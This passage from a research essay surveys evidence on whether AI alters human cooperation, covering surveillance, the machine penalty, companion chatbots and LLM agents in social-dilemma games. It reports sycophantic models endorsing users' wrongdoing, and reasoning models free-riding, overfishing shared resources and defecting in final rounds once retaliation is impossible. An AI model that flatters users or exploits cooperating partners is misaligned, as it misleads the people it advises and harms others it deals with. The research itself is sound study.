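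Young workers in general have had more trouble. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent compared with less exposed work. In their August 2026 update, employment in this group was 19 per cent below that of its peers. This is consistent with the first part of Turchin's forecast. But the 2025 paper found that employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Also, not all of these young workers were graduates or hoped for positions of power. In early 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that about 41 per cent of recent graduates were in jobs that did not require a degree, but the figure had been around 40 per cent for most of the previous three decades. None of these figures measures whether disappointed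 graduates have become less cooperative or joined a movement against the government.

Turchin's record gives some reason to take him seriously. In 2010 he predicted serious political violence in the United States by about 2020, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol. But one successful prediction is weak support for a theory about thousands of years of history, especially since it can be hard to tell who counts as an aspiring member of the elite until they have caused trouble. Grossmann objected that other rich democracies also have more graduates and more rich people than they used to and have not collapsed, and that protest and crime in America had both fallen by 2023. Turchin replied that periods of unrest usually last 10 to 20 years, and that wages and the number of frustrated aspirants had not improved.

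Zeng, Blank and Schroeder, in *Using AI to model future societal instability* (2025), instead expect the strain to come from governments running short of money, because too few workers will be paying for too many pensioners. The proportion of China's population aged 15 to 64 peaked in 2010 and is likely to be about 15 percentage points lower by 2050, compared with a fall of about four points in the United States and two in Sweden and India. They therefore predict a fiscal crisis in China and slower, more manageable tensions elsewhere. They also reject the idea that underpaid graduates are dangerous, arguing that groups with high status and low incomes have long existed without causing instability.

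Zeng and colleagues support that last claim with examples from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu but don't test it. Their forecast mostly extends recent trends in a straight line, and their model doesn't measure cooperation. But AI should affect the two kinds of strain differently. If machines did the work of missing workers, and governments could tax the proceeds, the shortage of money for pensions would ease. The same machines would leave more graduates without the careers they expected. A country with healthy public finances and many displaced graduates would be a good test of which theory is right.

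Turchin's theory may also apply best to the period before AI is very powerful. Counter-elites become dangerous to rulers when they can lead crowds, win over soldiers or bring government to a halt. Rulers with automated armies and bureaucracies would have less to fear from counter-elites, however many there were.

### Informers and cameras

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Many informers spied on colleagues, friends and occasionally spouses. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, 2021) compares counties with different numbers of informers on opposite sides of the borders between administrative districts, which ran their spying separately. Years after the Stasi had gone, people in the more heavily spied-on counties trusted each other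 and public institutions less, and earned less.

AI surveillance might damage trust between people less than informers did. East Germans who told a joke at dinner had to wonder which guest would report it, but people who know a device is recording them can still trust their guests. That difference would shrink if the recording device were also someone's assistant or companion, and people might stop speaking openly to anyone who had one. The Stasi study cannot separate the fear of being watched from the fear of being betrayed by a friend, so it provides little evidence of how far its results would apply to machines.

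Surveillance can also change what people are willing to do unprompted. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave people 120 points, some of which they could pass to a partner, who received double the amount passed. The partner could insist on a minimum or leave them free to choose. People gave about 23 points when left free but 17.5 when the partner insisted on at least 10. When the minimum was 20, they gave about 25 if the partner insisted on it and 20 if left free. Later versions of the experiment have generally found a smaller loss from control. A ruler who could monitor people only loosely might therefore lose some of their goodwill and get little in return, though one with near-perfect monitoring could do without their goodwill.

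Some rulers try to prevent only the kinds of cooperation that threaten them. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors of Chinese social media often left harsh criticism of the government alone. But the censors removed posts that might bring people together for a protest or another joint activity, even when the posts supported the government. Under such a system, people can willingly run a food bank or look after each other's children, but they can't organise a rent strike.

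Even when many people are discontented, a government may be able to prevent a protest by stopping only a few of them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose ten residents of a street are angry enough to demonstrate. One would do it alone, another would join if she saw one person demonstrating, a third if he saw two, and so on. All ten end up demonstrating. But if the police detain the first resident that morning, the second sees nobody and stays at home, and so do the other eight. AI that could identify the few people willing to go first would let a government keep everyone else at home without threatening them.

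People excluded from power have still organised on a huge scale. After the Polish strikes of August 1980, around ten million people joined Solidarity, a trade union independent of the communist government, in a country of about 36 million. Having little say in how the country was run gave them a common cause. But Solidarity relied mainly on strikes, which worked because the government needed shipyards, mines and railways that could not run without the union's members.

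East Germans also cooperated despite the Stasi. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, although many expected the security forces to shoot. Thousands of armed police and soldiers were waiting, but the local commanders held them back when they saw the size of the crowd. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The marchers needed to trust each other enough to turn up, and they needed several dozen officials and officers to decide against a massacre. If machines had been guarding Leipzig, the marchers might have trusted each other just as much, but whoever controlled the machines would have decided whether to shoot.

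## Does using AI change how people treat each other?

The people who marched through Leipzig had learned whom they could trust from years of dealing with one another. People who take their questions, quarrels and small talk to AI get less of that experience. Norm leakage may also change how they treat the people they still deal with. Researchers can study both effects now because so many people already use AI. But many experiments measure only how people treat machines, which is easier to observe than how they treat each other afterwards but is weaker evidence of whether AI changes human relationships.

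### The machine penalty

People tend to cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine than with a human, a pattern called the machine penalty. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues showed it in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). About 700 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a program, and the researchers told some of them the truth about their partner and lied to the rest. The program was better than people at getting partners to cooperate, but it lost this advantage when players thought it was a machine.

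Distrust does not seem to explain why people cooperate less with AI. In nine experiments that Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), participants expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a person, but they returned its cooperation less often, took advantage of it more and felt less guilty about it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, conclude that responding to a partner's behaviour and feeling that one owes the partner something are separate parts of cooperation, so people can respond to a machine's behaviour without feeling that they owe it anything.

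People can be much less willing to cooperate with a partner they think is a bot. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, asked 2,053 American adults to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Every partner was a simple program, but the researchers told some participants that it was a person. The odds of cooperating were 0.35 times as high when participants were told their partner was a bot. If 60 per cent of people would cooperate with a human partner, that ratio implies that about 34 per cent would cooperate with a bot. The gap in a whole population would probably be smaller, because the ratio comes from a model that accounts for differences between individuals.

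Participants increasingly exploited bots that always cooperated, but by the seventh round they were cooperating more with a bot that always defected than with a supposed person who did the same. They may have hoped to coax the bot into cooperating, or taken its defections less personally.

The penalty also depends on the country and on whether players can reward and punish one another. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus and colleagues found that Americans exploited a cooperative AI more than a cooperative person, while people in Japan treated the two about equally. Kinga Makovi and colleagues found in 2025 that letting players punish one another increased cooperation in groups whose members believed all their partners were machines. The penalty persisted with punishment alone but disappeared when players could also give rewards.

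People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, but better machines may shrink this "machine penalty". *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Zhen Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,152 people could exchange messages with their partners before playing a game that tested cooperation. AI agents instructed to be fair got about as much cooperation as human partners did, while selfish and purely cooperative agents got less. The fair agents occasionally broke their promises, as people do.

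Mutzner and colleagues found no penalty in their groups of three people and one program. The program's behavior also made little difference. Groups gave about as much with a program that contributed nothing as with one that contributed everything. Players contributed about 0.14 tokens more for each extra token the others had contributed in the previous round. But the experiment was too small to detect modest differences between the programs, and one free-rider is hard to notice when players see only the group's total.

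### Why cheating a machine is weak evidence

The machine penalty does not imply that people will treat each other worse, because it shows that players distinguish between people and machines. A player who cheats another person takes money that person wanted to keep. A program has no use for money, so cheating it may harm nobody. Many people lie and steal in video games but are honest with their friends.

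A large machine penalty might be reassuring, because people who draw a sharp line between machines and humans should be less likely to carry habits across it. Someone who treats a chatbot exactly like a colleague would show no penalty, but might more easily learn from the chatbot to expect instant obedience from colleagues. This is only a conjecture, and researchers could test it by checking whether the people who exploit machines most also treat the next person they deal with worst.

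The argument is different when a machine acts for somebody, because mistreating the machine can harm that person. A driver who cuts in front of a self-driving car, knowing it will always brake, delays its passengers. If this became common, people could do each other a good deal of harm while thinking they were only mistreating machines.

### The next person they meet

After the ten rounds with a program, Harrell and Traeger had each participant play ten more with another participant. Those who had played with a supposed bot cooperated less in these later rounds than those who had played with a supposed human. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times as high, even after the researchers allowed for how cooperative each participant had been in the first ten rounds. In the earlier example, cooperation would fall from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent.

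The first partner's behavior also mattered. People whose partner had played tit-for-tat had about three times the odds of cooperating with the next person, compared with people whose partner had played at random. The effect was similar for bots and supposed humans. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that people who had played with a tit-for-tat bot would be somewhat more cooperative afterwards than people who had played with a supposed human who played at random. How a bot is designed to behave may therefore affect later cooperation more than the fact that it is a bot.

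In this first study, people who had played with bots were always paired with each other afterwards, so each could have discouraged the other from cooperating. Harrell and Traeger removed this problem in a second study by pairing people regardless of their earlier partners, and again found that people cooperated less after playing with bots. Gu and colleagues note that participants felt less empathy towards bots, which statistically explained part of the later change.

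A harder problem is that the experiment had no group that went straight to the second game. It only compares people who first played with a bot to people who first played with a person. The bot may have made people less cooperative, or ten rounds with a human partner may have made them more so. Either effect would matter if AI replaced human contact. But if people used AI in time they would otherwise have spent alone, only harm from the bot itself would be a reason to worry. The second game also began almost immediately, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last even a few hours.

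Other spillovers are smaller or harder to interpret. In experiments with 1,261 participants, Tey and colleagues found that people who knew they had talked to an AI were harsher judges by 0.24 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from that group would be harsher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 57 per cent of the time. Gu and colleagues also cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which people who had met an unfair AI were less willing to punish an unfair person on someone else's behalf. This is a loss of cooperation because the punisher gives something up to protect others.

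Mutzner and colleagues also looked for carry-over and found none. After their ten rounds in a group, participants played a single prisoner's dilemma with a member of that group, and the label on the fourth player made no clear difference. This may be because two of their three partners had been human throughout. People who interact with AI alongside other people might be less affected than people who interact with it alone.

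### Giving way on a narrow road

Machines can also affect how people treat each other by making part of a decision for them. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested this in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, with 150 pairs of people who drove small robot cars over the internet. The two cars in each pair approached each other on a single-lane road, and a car that left the road lost three quarters of its speed. Players earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end quickly, and nothing if they took more than 30 seconds. Each pair played ten rounds, so the two drivers could share the loss by taking turns to give way.

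Some cars automatically braked before a collision, some steered off the road, and some did both. Half the pairs in the main experiment could also send each other the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you". The table shows the percentage of rounds in which drivers were taking turns, with 15 pairs in each cell.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 24.7 |
| Automatic braking | 7.3 | 32.0 |
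| Automatic steering | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Automatic braking left drivers to decide who should go first and gave them more time to do it. With automatic steering, most drivers went straight ahead at speed and let the car swerve for them. Drivers with automatic steering sent a message in 15.3 per cent of cases, compared with 42.3 per cent for drivers without assistance, and their messages often came too late for the other driver to see.

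Much of this was a sensible response to a change in the game. Suppose a driver gets 10 units for a clear run but loses 4 by swerving. Without assistance, two drivers who both go straight crash and get nothing, so each wants to swerve if the other won't. Drivers who take turns swerving average 8, and drivers who both swerve get 6. Now suppose automatic steering swerves at the last moment and deducts only 3. Going straight is now always better for the individual, who gets 7 if the other driver also goes straight and 10 if the other swerves, compared with 6 for swerving in either case.

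In this example, two drivers would still do best by taking turns, but drivers in the experiment did not lose money by giving up turn-taking. When drivers could send messages, those with automatic steering earned about 65 cents a round, while those without assistance earned 56 cents. The drivers with automatic steering also earned more on average than the unassisted pairs who managed to take turns. Turn-taking also ends when a town builds a second lane, and few people would call that a loss of cooperation.

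Two results are harder to explain by incentives alone. When cars both braked and steered automatically, drivers could earn the most by taking turns, yet they rarely did so, even when they could send messages. In a separate test, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering, then five without it. After the researchers switched it off, the pairs gave way no more often than would be expected if it had stayed on. But five rounds gave them little time to start a new custom, and a sample of 15 pairs could easily miss a partial recovery. The test shows that drivers did not start taking turns immediately, but it doesn't establish that they had lost the ability or the wish to cooperate.

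*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 120 pairs that compared the physical robot cars with virtual ones. Again, nobody with automatic steering took turns. One driver said he "wasn't really concerned about the other driver". The results for physical cars are almost the same as in the 2023 paper, and both papers report that unassisted drivers with messages took turns in 24.7 per cent of rounds. The two papers may share data, so only the virtual cars clearly count as new evidence. Unassisted drivers of virtual cars took turns in 15.3 per cent of rounds without messages and 17.3 per cent with them.

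### Bots inside human groups

Selfish machines could also lower cooperation by joining a group. Christakis and his colleagues ran an experiment in which several thousand people could give money to their neighbours in a network, and the researchers doubled each gift. About two thirds of players were generous early on, but a few selfish bots ended cooperation. In his 2019 magazine account, Christakis does not say how far giving fell in groups without bots, which matters because cooperation usually declines in such games anyway.

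*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) shows how large the ordinary decline in cooperation can be. The study put 1,024 people into 64 groups of 16. In each of 30 rounds, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents. Without bots, the share of players who did so fell from 65.1 to 36.4 per cent. Bots that always cooperated, or that played tit-for-tat, made little difference.

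Other bots offered players a chance to change their neighbours, which the players could refuse. The table gives the average percentage of people who cooperated at the start and end, with eight groups in each row.

| What the bots offered | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1 | 36.4 |
| A new link to someone who cooperated | 69.9 | 31.7 |
| A change of link at random | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| A chance to drop someone who defected | 60.4 | 79.4 |

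Introducing people to cooperators backfired because it also gave free-riders new people to exploit. Helping people drop defectors let cooperators form clusters, in which they eventually earned more than defectors. The groups that improved happened to start lowest, so their 19-point rise probably overstates the method's effect, but they still ended about 11 points above the average starting level of all the groups. The method also worked when players knew which neighbours were bots.

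A machine's effect on a group depends on what it makes possible for the people in it. In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* (Shirado, Hou and Jung, 2023), 496 people in 120 small networks shared resources with each other. Bots that always returned what they received did little to reduce inequality, but bots that shared nothing improved the group's welfare if they occupied a particular position in the network, because they evened out the bargaining power of the people around them.

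The players in all these experiments had real money at stake, which makes the results better evidence than a survey. But the bots only chose between two buttons, following a few fixed rules. An AI that talks to people, remembers them and gives advice could influence them in ways that researchers can't study with such simple bots.

### Advice that takes the user's side

People now ask chatbots what to do after a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. When shown online forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

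The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. Those who read the flattering reply were 28 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a difference of about one and a half points on a seven-point scale. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, a difference of about half a point.

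The experiment with real conflicts is more convincing, and its effect was about a third as large. But in both experiments, Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and did not check whether anybody apologised. Somebody who feels fully in the right after a chat may still ring her sister the next day because she misses her, and people may put off an intended apology for years.

The study also compared two kinds of AI with each other and had no group that went without AI. The franker chatbot may plausibly have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been on their own, because it was more likely to mention the other person and how things looked to them. If so, AI could help repair relationships. Friends often take our side too, although a friend who knows both people may be less quick to do so.

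Companies still have a commercial incentive to offer chatbots that flatter users. Participants rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and were more willing to use that chatbot again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore give people replies they prefer while making them slightly worse at ending quarrels, and some of the harm would fall on people who had never used the product.

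### Questions that nobody posts

Outside the laboratory, the clearest decline has happened on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Users posted roughly 100,000 questions a month when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By December 2025 they were posting about 4,000. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, other people lose the chance to help or to read the answer.

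Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT. Monthly questions had peaked at around 200,000 in 2014, and many users complained that moderators closed their questions as duplicates. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from this decline, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared the site with similar ones in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), they estimated that ChatGPT had reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25 per cent within six months, with declines in both good and poor posts.

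The 25 per cent figure is the best estimate of the fall that AI caused in those months. Nobody can attribute the whole later fall to AI, though better models probably account for much of it. Even if AI caused the fall, the programmers may have been just as willing to help but had fewer questions to answer.

Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024) that programming communities on Reddit showed no similar decline in participation in the first months after ChatGPT's release. They suggest that people went there partly for each other's company. Reddit as a whole reported about 116 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, roughly a fifth more than a year earlier. But search engines were sending it more visitors, and people who read a forum don't necessarily help anyone there.

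Wikipedia has so far kept its volunteers better than its readers. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year. It blamed AI summaries in search results and young people's preference for video, and warned that fewer visitors could mean fewer new volunteers. The foundation had just improved its detection of bots that pose as readers, so the figures are hard to compare with older ones.

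Studies disagree about whether ChatGPT has reduced editing on Wikipedia. Neal Reeves, Wenjie Yin and Elena Simperl compared 12 language editions in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) and found no fall in the number of edits or editors. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Liang Lyu and colleagues, 2025) looked at individual articles and found that editing declined more on those that resembled what ChatGPT could write. The studies could both be right if volunteers moved from subjects that AI covers well to those it doesn't, in which case they would be contributing as much as before.

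Programmers who work on open-source software share code that anyone may use, but the number of contributions no longer measures how much people give. GitHub, the largest host of such projects, counted more than a billion contributions to public projects in its 2025 report, more than the year before. A volunteer can now quickly submit code that an AI agent wrote in a minute, and somebody else has to read it. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because AI-written reports of imaginary flaws were wasting their time.

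AI also changes what the most committed volunteers do. GitHub gave the maintainers of popular projects free access to its coding assistant. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues, compares people just above and just below the cut-off for free access. Those with the assistant spent a larger share of their activity on writing code and about a quarter less on managing the project, which includes discussing problems and reviewing other people's work. They might have become less interested in working with others, or they might have needed less coordination to write the same code.

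### Colleagues

The Anthropic engineers who ask Claude before asking a colleague build AI for a living, so they are not typical workers. A broader experiment, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, 2025), studied more than 6,000 office workers at dozens of large firms, some of whom were randomly given an AI assistant. Workers who used it spent less time on email, but their time in meetings did not change significantly.

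This is useful evidence because the tool was assigned at random and software recorded what workers did. It counts against the idea that office workers with AI quickly withdraw from each other. But meetings are often compulsory, and a worker can attend as many as before but stop going to colleagues' desks to ask for help. The assistant also fitted into programs the firms already used, whereas workers who hand whole projects to AI agents may have less to discuss.

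At Procter & Gamble, 776 employees worked on new product ideas either alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues report in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025) that people working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it, which might lead a manager to conclude that the pairs are unnecessary. The researchers decided who worked alone, so their results do not show whether employees with AI would choose to work alone or be less willing to help a colleague who asked.

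### Companion chatbots and loneliness

A companion chatbot is a program designed for conversation and emotional support. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that people's loneliness fell about as much after talking to one as after talking to another person. The benefit recurred over a week of daily use. These were immediate feelings, which might improve without any change in how many friends a person has.

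Longer trials have been less encouraging. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot most reported greater emotional dependence on it and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, and some may have used it more because their friends were away. Gu and colleagues point out that the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show that the chatbot caused the difference.

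Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial, with about 3,500 people, that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). After a month, emotional conversations had not clearly benefited participants' psychological or social health, though some had become attached to the AI.

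*Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot in reducing loneliness over time?* (Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Nearly 300 first-year university students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another student they did not know, or writing a short journal. Texting a fellow student reduced loneliness more than journaling did, but texting the chatbot was no better than journaling. New students are surrounded by potential friends, so a chatbot might do more for someone who isn't, such as a housebound widower.

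Loneliness is a poor measure of cooperation, because a person who feels less lonely might have more energy for his neighbours or less reason to visit them. The two-week trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people gave up AI assistants and saw more of others, came closer to measuring what people do. But the time friends spend together does not measure how willing they are to help each other, for example by lending money.

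### The study nobody has done

The experiments on bots and drivers observed behaviour towards people, but only for minutes. Some field studies cover months or years, but they count posts, edits and emails. In their 2026 review, Yasseri and colleagues write that AI "neither consistently erodes nor consistently strengthens cooperation". They think the effect depends on incentives, the machine's role and the group's rules. The reviews they cite for the quoted claim date from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT spread, but the newer experiments they discuss have equally mixed results.

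They also distinguish a habit that persists after an encounter from a social norm, which exists only when people share expectations and reinforce them in each other. A driver who stops giving way for five rounds has at most a habit. They call for research that follows people's use of AI and their later relationships over time to learn whether such habits become norms.

The missing study would therefore be long-term and would mainly measure how people treat each other. Researchers could choose some participants at random and help them use AI less for a year. They could record how often people in each group returned favours, how much they gave in games with strangers, and whether they helped when a friend moved house. Since few people are good judges of their own helpfulness, friends and colleagues who did not know which group a participant was in could report on how helpful the participant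 was. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, the study would need about 1,600 people in each group, even if nobody dropped out or ignored the instructions.

Such a trial could detect changes in individuals but might miss a change in norms, because people who gave up AI would still live and work among people who used it. To detect a change in norms, researchers would have to assign whole schools, workplaces or villages to use AI or go without it. They would also have to start soon, while there are still places where people can manage without AI.

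## Would AI agents acting for people cooperate, and for whose benefit?

A village that managed without AI would still have to deal with banks, suppliers and government offices that used it. AI agents, systems that act towards a goal, often on behalf of a person or organisation, may come to handle many of those dealings. If one agent sells a farmer's grain to another agent, and a third allocates water among farms, the farmer's income will depend partly on how the agents deal with one another.

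Researchers can study whether AI agents cooperate by having them play the games that economists use with people. But an agent that cooperates well in these games may not be good for the public, because its cooperation helps the people whom the agents represent and may harm everyone else.

### From apples to fish

The early work used programs that learned by trial and error. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and four colleagues had two such programs collect apples on a small grid, where each could fire a beam to temporarily remove the other from the game. The programs mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more when apples were scarce. Programs with larger neural networks were more aggressive in this game. In a second game, the programs played wolves that earned more by hunting together, and those with larger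 networks cooperated more.

Language models let researchers describe a dilemma in words. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave five language-model agents a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches, and the remaining fish then doubled, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. If each agent catches 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each catches 15, the stock recovers only to 50, and the same catch would empty the lake the following month. Most models overfished until the stock collapsed, and even the best one sustained it in only about half of its runs.

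In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes let agents give resources to one another, and each recipient got twice what the giver gave up. The more successful half of each generation passed its strategies on to the next. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous over ten generations, but groups of GPT-4o agents did not. Some Claude groups did far better than others, depending on the strategies they happened to start with.

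### Models that work out that free-riding pays

Reasoning models are language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared them with ordinary models in a four-player public goods game. The game doubled all contributions and split them equally among the players, so a player who contributed one unit got half a unit of it back. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials of a single round.

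| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

Prompting GPT-4o to break its decision into 15 steps cut its rate of contributing from 96 to 33 per cent. The reasoning model o1 also enforced norms less often than GPT-4o. After seeing one player treat another badly, it paid to punish the offender in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o.

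Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. A customer who compared the two models within a mixed group would choose o1, but if every customer did so, they would all earn less than if they had all chosen GPT-4o.

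*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used groups of seven agents, 15 rounds and a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, agents could join a group whose members could reward and punish each other, or one whose members could not. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about as much as people did in the experiment the game was based on. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But two versions of another reasoning model, o3-mini, stayed at around 10 tokens and rarely free-rode, so the title overstates how uniform the pattern is. Every model mainly used rewards, whereas people in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded.

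A model's developer may affect how much it cooperates more than whether it reasons. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 69 to 71.5 per cent for four leading Anthropic models and 1.5 to 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's two newest small models. The developer explained more of the variation than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability. This fits the small effect of reasoning on Claude 3.7, and suggests that developers can train models to keep cooperating even after they have worked out that they would gain more by free-riding.

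The amount of history in a model's prompt can also change how often it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99.1 per cent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when its prompt included one past round, but 25.3 per cent when it included 80. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in both cases. A company could therefore make some agents less cooperative by giving them longer records of past interactions.

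Human experiments are a poor guide to how groups of agents will behave. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested models in a repeated public goods game, in which people's contributions usually decline. Of the 11 models with complete results, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same amount and one contributed less. Eight had started close to the human level, so a test of only the first round would have shown most of them contributing about as much as people do.

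### Reputation, retaliation and the last round

The public goods experiments that found free-riding gave agents little opportunity for direct reciprocity. Li and Shirado ran ten-round games without telling the models in advance that there would be more rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the agents' labels every round, so no agent could return a favour to a particular partner.

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested models in a game where their partner could reciprocate. Each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one scripted partner. If both cooperated, they earned 5 points each, and if both defected, they earned 3 each. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 2. The researchers told the model beforehand that its partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown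 reputation. The partner then played either generously or extortionately, which meant cooperating just often enough to encourage the model to keep cooperating. After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's facial expression.

The reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 52 to 57 per cent of rounds. Three older models without reasoning ranged from 43 per cent for GPT-4o to 57 per cent for Claude 3.5. The newer models were no less cooperative overall, but their cooperation depended heavily on the partner. They cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. They cooperated 62 per cent of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 42 per cent with those who had a bad one.

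Facial expressions affected the older models more than the reasoning models. The older models cooperated about 55 per cent of the time when the partner showed cooperative expressions, such as regret after exploiting the model, and 44 per cent when the expressions were competitive. Expressions had no clear overall effect on the reasoning models, although Gemini 3 responded slightly. An agent that ignores expressions may be harder to manipulate, but it may also miss a sincere apology.

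Some of the older models' generosity may have been confusion. De Melo and colleagues also gave the models a game in which cooperating was always best for both players. The reasoning models always cooperated, but the older models did so only about 60 per cent of the time. Since the older models often turned down a free gain in this game, they may not have understood what they were giving up when they were generous in another.

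The reasoning models differed most in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. With a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but otherwise its choice depended partly on the partner's expressions. Someone who knew which model a business used could plan for this, for example by refusing to pay in advance for a final delivery if the business used GPT-5.2.

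These results suggest that reasoning makes models follow the incentives of a game more closely, unless they have been trained to do otherwise. This would explain why they free-ride in a single round but reciprocate over 20 rounds. However, the newer models also differ from the older ones in size, training data and safety training, so the change in behavior may not come from reasoning alone. The models also played against partners that followed fixed scripts, whereas a real rival would adapt.

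### Agreeing on a convention

Agents can also settle on common practices without anyone in charge. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and asked both to name a letter from a list of ten. The two agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see only its last five meetings, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. The whole population still settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested.

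Nobody gives anything up by agreeing on a letter, so this is coordination rather than cooperation. But a convention can favour some people over others, for instance if agents settle on a standard fee or on who pays for late delivery. Testing agents one at a time might not reveal which convention they will choose as a group. In games with two letters, groups of agents that individually showed no preference at first tended to settle on one particular letter. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) likewise finds that coordination can strengthen, create or reverse the biases of individual agents, depending partly on the number of agents.

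A few agents could sometimes change a group's established choice of letter by always using a different one. With Llama-3-70B, a single agent in a group of 48 (2 per cent) was enough in the easiest case. With Llama-2-70b, it could take 67 per cent of the population. Whether a company that controlled a small share of the agents in a market could change the conventions of all the others might therefore depend on the model.

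### Well-behaved agents in badly behaved teams

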